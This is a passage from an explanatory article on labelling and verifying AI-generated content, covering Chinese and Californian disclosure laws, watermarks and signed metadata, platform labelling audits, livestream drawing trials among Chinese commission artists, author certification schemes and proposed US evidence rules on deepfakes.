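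China's measures reach further, because platforms and ordinary users have duties too. AI services must add hidden labels to a file's metadata, and many kinds of service must also add labels that people can see or hear. Users must declare AI content when they post it. Platforms must check each file, and the notice they add depends on what they find. If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform labels the content as synthetic. If only the user has declared it, the platform labels it as possibly synthetic. If there is no hidden label or declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected synthetic.

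That "suspected" notice has the authority of a label but rests on a detector's judgment. A platform that receives ten million human-made posts a day and wrongly suspects one in a thousand would mislabel 10,000 of them daily. The measures forbid anyone to fabricate labels or harm others by labelling improperly, which gives the people affected some ground for complaint. A user can also ask an AI service for a copy without the visible label. The service must first make clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it, and must then keep records for at least six months.

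Chinese companies seem to have complied quickly, at least on the surface. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) lists DeepSeek, Douyin and Xiaohongshu among those that added watermarks, notices or detection tools. Zhipu AI's chatbot adds a disclaimer to any text that users copy from it.

California's AI disclosure law took effect in August 2026. The original version covered companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users. These companies had to offer users the option of a visible label and put a hidden one in every image, video or recording, with the company's name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. They also had to provide a free detection tool. The duties apply to companies, so people who post AI images have none.

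California changed the law again within weeks. SB 1000, which was enacted on 30 September and took effect immediately, removed the million-user threshold, narrowed the exemption for media companies and rewrote the duties on detection and disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would also have dropped the duty to offer a visible label, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1000* (2026). From January 2027, the 2025 amendments require platforms with more than two million monthly users to show people any provenance data they find, and prohibit them from knowingly removing it.

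### Signed metadata and watermarks

These laws depend on marks that software can read, and companies mainly use two kinds. One is signed metadata, such as Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta, OpenAI, Sony and the Associated Press, oversees the Content Credentials standard. When a camera, editing program or image generator saves a file, it can attach a record of the device or AI system that made the file and any later edits. It also computes a short digital fingerprint of the picture and signs the record and the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the picture or the record has changed since.

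This metadata is tamperproof, as The Washington Post calls it, only in the sense that changes can be detected. Anyone can remove the whole record, for instance by taking a screenshot, and the copy then looks like a file that never had one. The signature confirms only who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. The standard allows the signer to leave out the field stating that AI made the picture, so a file can carry a valid record of human authorship while a watermark in its pixels identifies it as AI-generated.

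A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. Google's SynthID alters an image, recording or video in ways that people cannot perceive but Google's detector can. According to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), Google first opened the detector to journalists and early testers and has since added it to Gemini, Chrome and Search. A screenshot usually preserves the pattern because it copies the pixels, but heavy compression, filters or editing can damage it. The EBU's team also saw the detector miss a Google image that had been photographed on a screen. Because the detector looks for Google's own mark, a picture without one could still have come from another company's generator.

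Text offers less room to hide a mark. In one common design, a secret key sorts the possible next words into a favoured half and an unfavoured half at each step, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured half. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can count. If g of a text's n words are favoured, the detector compares g with the n/2 that unmarked text would contain on average:

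z = (g − n/2) / (½√n)

Suppose that 60% of the words are favoured. A 200-word passage then has 120 favoured words, which gives a z of 2.8, and unmarked text would reach that count only about once in 350 passages. A 25-word message has 15, which gives a z of 1.0, and about one in five unmarked messages would reach that count. The detector therefore provides little evidence about a short message. Rewording a longer text also weakens detection, because it replaces marked words with unmarked ones.

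### How often platforms show the marks

The hidden marks help ordinary viewers only if platforms read them and show a notice. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, published in March 2026, a journalist made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

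Whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the platform, partly because companies record AI use in different places. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* explains that Meta AI uses a field in the photo metadata that news agencies have long relied on. Instagram recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because they were not reading that field. OpenAI and Google use C2PA records, which Meta did not seem to be adding to its own images even though it sits on C2PA's steering committee.

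These figures make it possible to work out what a missing label is worth. Let π be the share of pictures in a feed that are AI-made and s the share of those that the platform labels, and assume that it never labels a genuine photograph. Then:

P(AI | no label) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)]

The table applies the audit's labelling rates to two feeds, one in which half the pictures are AI-made and one in which a tenth are.

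| Platform | AI items labelled | Chance that an unlabelled picture is AI, if half are | If a tenth are |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn, Pinterest | 67% | 25% | 4% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 33% | 5% |
| TikTok | about 33% | 40% | 7% |
| Instagram | 14% | 46% | 9% |

On Instagram, the absence of a label barely changes the odds that a picture is machine-made. On LinkedIn it is some evidence of human work, but only for pictures like those in the audit, which came from companies that had promised to mark their output. Pictures from a generator that adds no mark are never labelled on this basis, so s is zero for them and the missing label is no evidence at all. People who trust pictures more because they are unlabelled are therefore making a mistake that helps forgers.

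All the platforms except Instagram had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025, which used 516 posts. Detection tools have lagged behind. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found them for six, and fooled all but one. In the EU, companies with older systems still had until December to provide a detector.

### Who complies, and who pays

Labels make people less likely to mistake machine output for human work where makers comply, and the makers most likely to comply are companies with a reputation to protect and a legal department. Someone running a romance scam with a generated face counts as a professional user under EU law if it brings in regular income, but is very unlikely to add a label. Open-source systems must also follow Article 50, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus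 on AI* (2026), but a person who runs one at home can remove the step that adds the mark.

The experiments suggest that this uneven compliance puts honest users at a disadvantage, because people trust them less when they label an image and may trust dishonest users more when they don't. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, similarly argues that the EU's rules can improve transparency and accountability but cannot by themselves deal with wider threats to European democracies, such as foreign interference.

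A label that wrongly identifies human work as machine output is more damaging than a stranger's wrong guess, because viewers usually assume that whoever attached it knew. A platform's label also appears beside the work wherever people see it on that platform, whereas a false accusation on Reddit is one comment among others.

Supporters of marking genuine work argue that honest creators would want to keep the marks, whereas forgers want to remove AI labels. A photojournalist, for example, benefits from a record showing that a camera took the picture. California has partly adopted the idea. Cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must, where technically feasible, embed a record of the maker, the device and the time by default. The Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) presents this as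 a way to help people decide for themselves what to trust.

A camera's signature is good evidence that a camera recorded something, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real. A forger can photograph an AI image on a good screen, and the camera will sign the result. The same trick defeated Google's detector. The signature would still be worth having, because such forgeries take more effort than typing a prompt.

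The more serious difficulty is that as more genuine photographs carry a camera's signature, genuine photographs without one become more suspect. Suppose that one picture in ten is AI-made and that none of those carries a signature. If a fifth of genuine photographs are signed, an unsigned picture has a 12% chance of being AI-made, only slightly above the 10% for all pictures. If nine in ten are signed, the chance rises to 53%. Wide adoption would therefore cast suspicion on people with old phones, on scanned family albums, and on witnesses who strip the data from their pictures because it might identify them.

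No device can record the origin of writing or drawing the way a camera can record the origin of a photograph. A word processor can record when someone typed a sentence, but the person may have been copying it from a chatbot in another window. Schemes that certify work as human-made therefore have to rely on what people can find out about how the author worked.

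## Checks in which people establish how a work was made

Anyone who judges a picture by how it looks depends on cues that a generator can copy. People can also check a picture's provenance using evidence outside the picture, such as who published it first, whether anyone watched the artist draw it, and what earlier versions exist. Better generators don't change that evidence, so provenance checks can keep working when judging by eye no longer does. They can still fail, because people lose, invent and misread records.

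The value of a check depends on how much more often human work passes it than machine work does:

odds that it is human after passing = odds before × P(passes | human) / P(passes | AI)

In the evidence experiment by Tan and colleagues, participants accepted real photographs about 1.9 times as often as AI images, so a participant's acceptance less than doubled the odds that a picture was genuine. Finding the same picture in a newspaper from 2010 would raise those odds far more.

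### Sources, drafts, questions and call-backs

Tracing an item to its first source means searching for earlier copies and checking who published them. An early date can settle whether a machine made the item, as it did for Bryan Perro's 2006 novel. Tracing can also expose a fake, or show that a genuine picture comes from a different event. But finding nothing proves very little, because a new, genuine photograph has no earlier copies either. Tracing therefore works best on widely shared pictures and worst on a private photograph from a stranger. The oldest copy online may also be the forger's own upload.

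An author can show how a work was made by sharing its draft history. Many word processors save earlier versions, and some tools record typing and pasting so that a reader can replay the writing. Months of false starts and moved paragraphs are hard to explain unless somebody worked on the text. But a person who retypes a chatbot's answer also leaves a history. It would probably be unusually smooth, unless they added mistakes and deletions, by hand or with software.

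A chatbot can produce a whole folder of successive drafts in an afternoon, but those drafts won't be in an email that a friend received two years ago. The most useful drafts are therefore those that left the author's control before anyone became suspicious.

Records are better at revealing AI use than at ruling it out. The AI tags in Thélyson Orélien's manuscript files were evidence against him, but their absence would have been weak evidence in his favor, because text retyped from a chatbot has no tags.

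Oral questioning tests whether people understand the work they say is theirs. A student should be able to explain the steps in their own proof, and a novelist should be able to say why a character changed between drafts. The method suits universities, which already examine doctoral candidates this way. But it tests only what someone knows when questioned, so a student who has studied a chatbot's essay carefully may defend it well, while the honest author of an essay from last spring may have forgotten much of it. People who are nervous or working in a second language may also seem to know less than they do. On a video call, the person can read answers from a chatbot on the same screen.

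Calling back on a known number is the simplest check, and it suits urgent requests by phone. The recipient hangs up and calls the supposed caller on a number they already had. The real person can then say whether they made the first call, however good a cloned voice is. The check fails if the swindler supplied the number or has taken over the real person's phone account, or if the real person doesn't answer. It also doesn't work with strangers, because the recipient has no earlier number for them.

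A question about a shared memory can work similarly, but only if the answer has never been written down. The system that imitated a researcher among his friends was trained on ten years of private messages, so it might well have answered correctly if asked what someone gave him for his birthday.

### Drawing live for a vote

Chinese online communities where people commission drawings have developed a check called the AI duidu, a bet that an artist accused of using AI settles by drawing on a livestream. Customers mostly order anime-style characters, often ones they invented, and pay partly for the artist's labour. Members strongly discourage AI use but disagree about whether tracing a generated image or using automated brushes counts.

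For their study, published in November 2026, Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part in at least one duidu. Eleven had been accusers, five intermediaries and three accused artists. Two had been both accuser and intermediary.

A duidu begins with a public challenge. One accuser posted a list of faults in a picture, including a braided chain that broke off where it met a string of beads, and offered to settle the question with a duidu. Accused artists often propose one themselves. Some first try to clear their names with a video of their process, which can add to the suspicion. Viewers distrusted one such video because it started with line work and showed no rough draft.

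The two sides then agree on terms. Each usually deposits money with an intermediary, commonly two to three times the price of the commission. The deposits are meant to stop either side from walking away and to compensate an artist who turns out to be innocent. Refusing is difficult because people tend to take an artist's refusal as a sign of guilt and an accuser's as a sign of slander. Many agreements are unwritten, and the rules sometimes change during the livestream or even after the result. One artist entered a duidu believing that finishing a drawing by hand was enough to win, and learned only after losing that this had never been the rule.

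Next, the artist draws a new picture while viewers watch. In seven cases the accuser chose the subject and revealed it only after the stream had begun, so that the artist had no time to generate an image to copy. In stricter versions, one device shares the artist's screen and another films their hands and desk. Streams usually last two hours, but some have run overnight. Audiences have ranged from three or four people to thousands.

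Finally, the community votes on whether the artist used AI in the disputed picture. Voters usually must be recognised artists or customers who can prove they have bought commissions. They look at technique more than resemblance, for example how the artist builds up a face, or whether an odd mistake in the disputed picture appears again in the new one. In one vote, 157 of 202 people decided the artist had used AI, and in another, 252 of 287 did.

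The participants reported 20 outcomes, some of which may concern the same case. Accusers won ten, artists won none, eight were cancelled and two were still in progress. One participant estimated that "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves this way.

Accusers may have won so often because they were right, and one participant suggested that people rarely challenge artists whose work has no visible problems. But a procedure that condemned everyone would produce the same record. Voters know the accusation before they watch, and nobody finds out afterwards how the disputed picture was made. The sample also leans heavily towards accusers, and Shen and colleagues warn that it may underrepresent cases that favoured the artist.

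Drawing on a livestream tests an artist's skill, not the origin of the disputed picture. An artist who can't draw anything like it will probably fail, and one participant thought ten minutes of sketching could be enough to show this in obvious cases. But a skilled artist who used AI to save time can pass. Nobody knows the real pass rates, but suppose that 90% of honest artists pass, along with 30% of those who used AI. Passing would multiply the odds that the artist was honest by three, and failing would multiply the odds that they had used AI by seven. If nerves made 40% of honest artists fail, failing would multiply the odds of AI use by only 1.75.

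Nerves probably affect how artists draw during these checks. One accused artist drew for four hours after a full day's work, and said that being mocked by viewers early on had ruined their concentration. Another duidu limited toilet breaks to five minutes. Some artists avoid making ordinary corrections on camera because they fear that redrawing a line will look suspicious.

People can also cheat by having someone else draw in the artist's place or by keeping a reference image just outside the camera's view. One intermediary disappeared with the money, and participants said that others had taken bribes.

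Artists who lost a duidu faced blacklisting and lost commissions, and some lost their certification on commission platforms. One accused artist whose duidu never reached a verdict reported the online abuse to the police, who opened a case. Most participants still thought the practice was worthwhile, mainly because it deters secret AI use. They had turned to livestreams because they believed AI could now fake easier kinds of proof, such as layered files and recordings of the drawing process.

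### Signed promises

Writers' organisations offer a less demanding check, a certificate based on the author's word. In the United States, the Authors Guild owns a certification mark called Human Authored. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, authors must verify their identity and sign an agreement for each book stating that it contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. They receive a registration number that readers can look up in a public database. Non-members pay $10 a title, and registering more than ten titles a year requires the Guild's permission.

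The agreement also defines AI use, which the novelists and agents in the disputes of 2026 often failed to do. It allows word-level spelling and grammar corrections and very general brainstorming. Having AI rewrite whole sentences disqualifies a book. Using AI to develop plot or characters goes against the spirit of the scheme, even if no AI-written words end up in the text. If Mia Ballard's account of her novel is accurate, the book would probably not qualify, although she wrote the story herself.

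The Guild does not test the books, because it knows of no reliable way to detect AI text. An identity check shows who signed the promise but not whether it is true. The Guild relies on the legal risk of lying, which could lead to claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement and possibly consumer fraud. Critics call this an honour system. The Guild replies that publishing contracts already work this way, since authors promise that a book is original and no publisher checks this independently before signing.

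In a reply on the website of the publishing commentator Jane Friedman, the Guild compared its mark to the "gluten free" labels on food. The legal mechanism is similar, but a laboratory can test bread for gluten, while someone who suspects a false Human Authored mark has to rely on a detector, a confession or the kind of records that people argued over in the cases of Orélien and Jerry Falade. This weakens the threat of a lawsuit, though it probably still deters authors with a reputation to lose.

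Other certificates set different standards. Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?* describes plans for a scheme called Authortegrity, which would combine software analysis of the text with a check by a person. It would count a book as human-authored if people created at least half of it. Readers who saw both marks would need to know the rules to understand that they mean different things.

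### How courts check recordings

Courts have long relied on people to say where a recording came from. Under Rule 901(a) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what that side claims. Testimony from someone who knows what the video shows is usually enough. The other side can still challenge the video in front of the jury.

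Participants in the experiment by Tan and colleagues misjudged more than a third of the pictures. They saw no testimony, case files or chain of custody (the record of who has held an item since its creation). Tan and colleagues warn that their result doesn't describe judges, jurors or forensic examiners, who would normally have that information. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 60.6%, probably because people spent longest on the pictures they couldn't decide about.

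Federal rules also let someone who knows a voice identify it on a recording, but such witnesses can be wrong too. In Barrington's study, listeners usually took a voice clone for the person it imitated. They didn't know the speakers, and a close relative might do better, but relying on that would be risky.

People can also deceive the court about where a recording came from. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government recordings of something that never happened. The recordings were convincing enough to produce an indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the fabrication became public when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI made the recordings.

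A committee of judges and lawyers has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for suspected AI fabrications. It would work in two steps, as Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains:

1. The side that calls an item fake must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI made all or part of it. Simply calling it a deepfake is not enough.
2. If that side succeeds, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

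A witness who vouches for the item would not usually meet the standard in the second step, because a good fake could have fooled the witness too.

The draft's first step also guards against the liar's dividend, since a party can't keep out a genuine recording just by pointing out that fakes exist. The committee notes that judges already have ways to stop lawyers from raising general doubts. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily a text message can be faked, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

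The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed eight kinds of evidence that could support a challenge. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the item. The others include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. Relying on such evidence makes sense given how poorly people judge by eye, but it creates a new problem for honest witnesses. If someone forwards a genuine recording through a messaging app and then loses the phone that held the original, the recording may have no metadata and no original file. The person who made it might then have to prove that it is real with little evidence.

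The rule is not in force, and may never be. According to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the committee decided in 2025 not to publish it for comment, but to keep it ready in case problems arose. In May 2026 the committee again concluded that the rule was not yet needed. Of the 931 federal judges who replied to a survey that January, only 15 (1.6%) had seen someone challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake. The survey could not count fakes that nobody questioned, and it left out state courts. The committee learned of the Texas case only because one judge mentioned it in a reply.

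The committee heard from experts in Boston on October 15. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports the companies' warnings about evidence. Brinsa adds that OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, doubted that a scientific method for detecting AI images would ever exist. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are nevertheless "inching toward mothballing" work on AI rules.

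A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence acknowledged to come from AI, which would probably include a detector's result on a disputed text. The revised version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. Public comment closed in February 2026, and in June the judiciary's standing committee sent the proposal back for more study, according to Proskauer. Several novelists lost contracts or prize nominations in 2026 partly because of detector scores, though no one was required to give such an explanation.

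### What these checks cost honest people

Proving that a work is human takes time, even for people who did nothing wrong. They have to save drafts, record their screens or answer questions about work they finished long ago. Records can also expose private matters, such as a novelist's notes about real relatives or the name of a confidential source in a journalist's drafts. One accused artist in the study by Shen and colleagues refused to show their hands and room on camera because they found the demand degrading.

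Some honest people can't prove how they made a work. They may write by hand and throw the pages away, share a computer, or work in short sessions over several months. A disability or anxiety can make a live demonstration impossible. Shen and colleagues note that a livestream suits artists who can work continuously in public, and that artists may avoid trying new styles if a sudden change attracts suspicion. Dishonest people can prepare for a check they expect, so routinely demanding drafts may lead them to fake some while excluding honest authors who never kept any.

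No one has a good estimate of how often these checks reach the wrong result. Shen and colleagues couldn't measure how often a duidu condemns an honest artist, because nobody knew for certain who had used AI. The survey of judges counted challenges, not mistaken rulings, and Tan's participants judged pictures without any record of where they came from. Researchers could measure the error rate by asking artists to make some pictures by hand and others with AI, then putting them through the procedure with voters who don't know which is which.

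The Guild defended its certificate by arguing that publishers rely on promises, but the same argument counts against making every author prove they wrote their own work. A more proportionate approach is to accept an author's word unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, as the draft court rule does with recordings.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 manuscripts, 50 of them written by AI. A detector flags 90% of the AI manuscripts and 0.6% of the human ones, the rates used earlier for Pangram. A check of drafts and an interview then catches 80% of the authors who used AI but wrongly fails 10% of honest authors. The last two figures are guesses, and the calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently.

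| | Check every author | Check only flagged authors |
|---|---|---|
| Honest authors who must prove their work | 950 | About 6 |
| Honest authors who wrongly fail | 95 | Fewer than 1 |
| AI manuscripts caught | 40 | 36 |

Checking everyone would catch four more AI manuscripts and wrongly reject about 94 more honest authors. The agency could also keep the interviews short and fully examine drafts only in the few cases where a large contract is at stake.

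Checking only flagged authors could force the same honest people to prove themselves repeatedly, because detectors may flag some groups more often than others, such as people writing in a second language. A detector's flag should therefore start a check, not decide its result. The accused person should also be able to choose which evidence to offer. An artist who freezes in front of an audience may have two years of sketches to show, and one who threw the sketches away may be able to explain the decisions in the picture.
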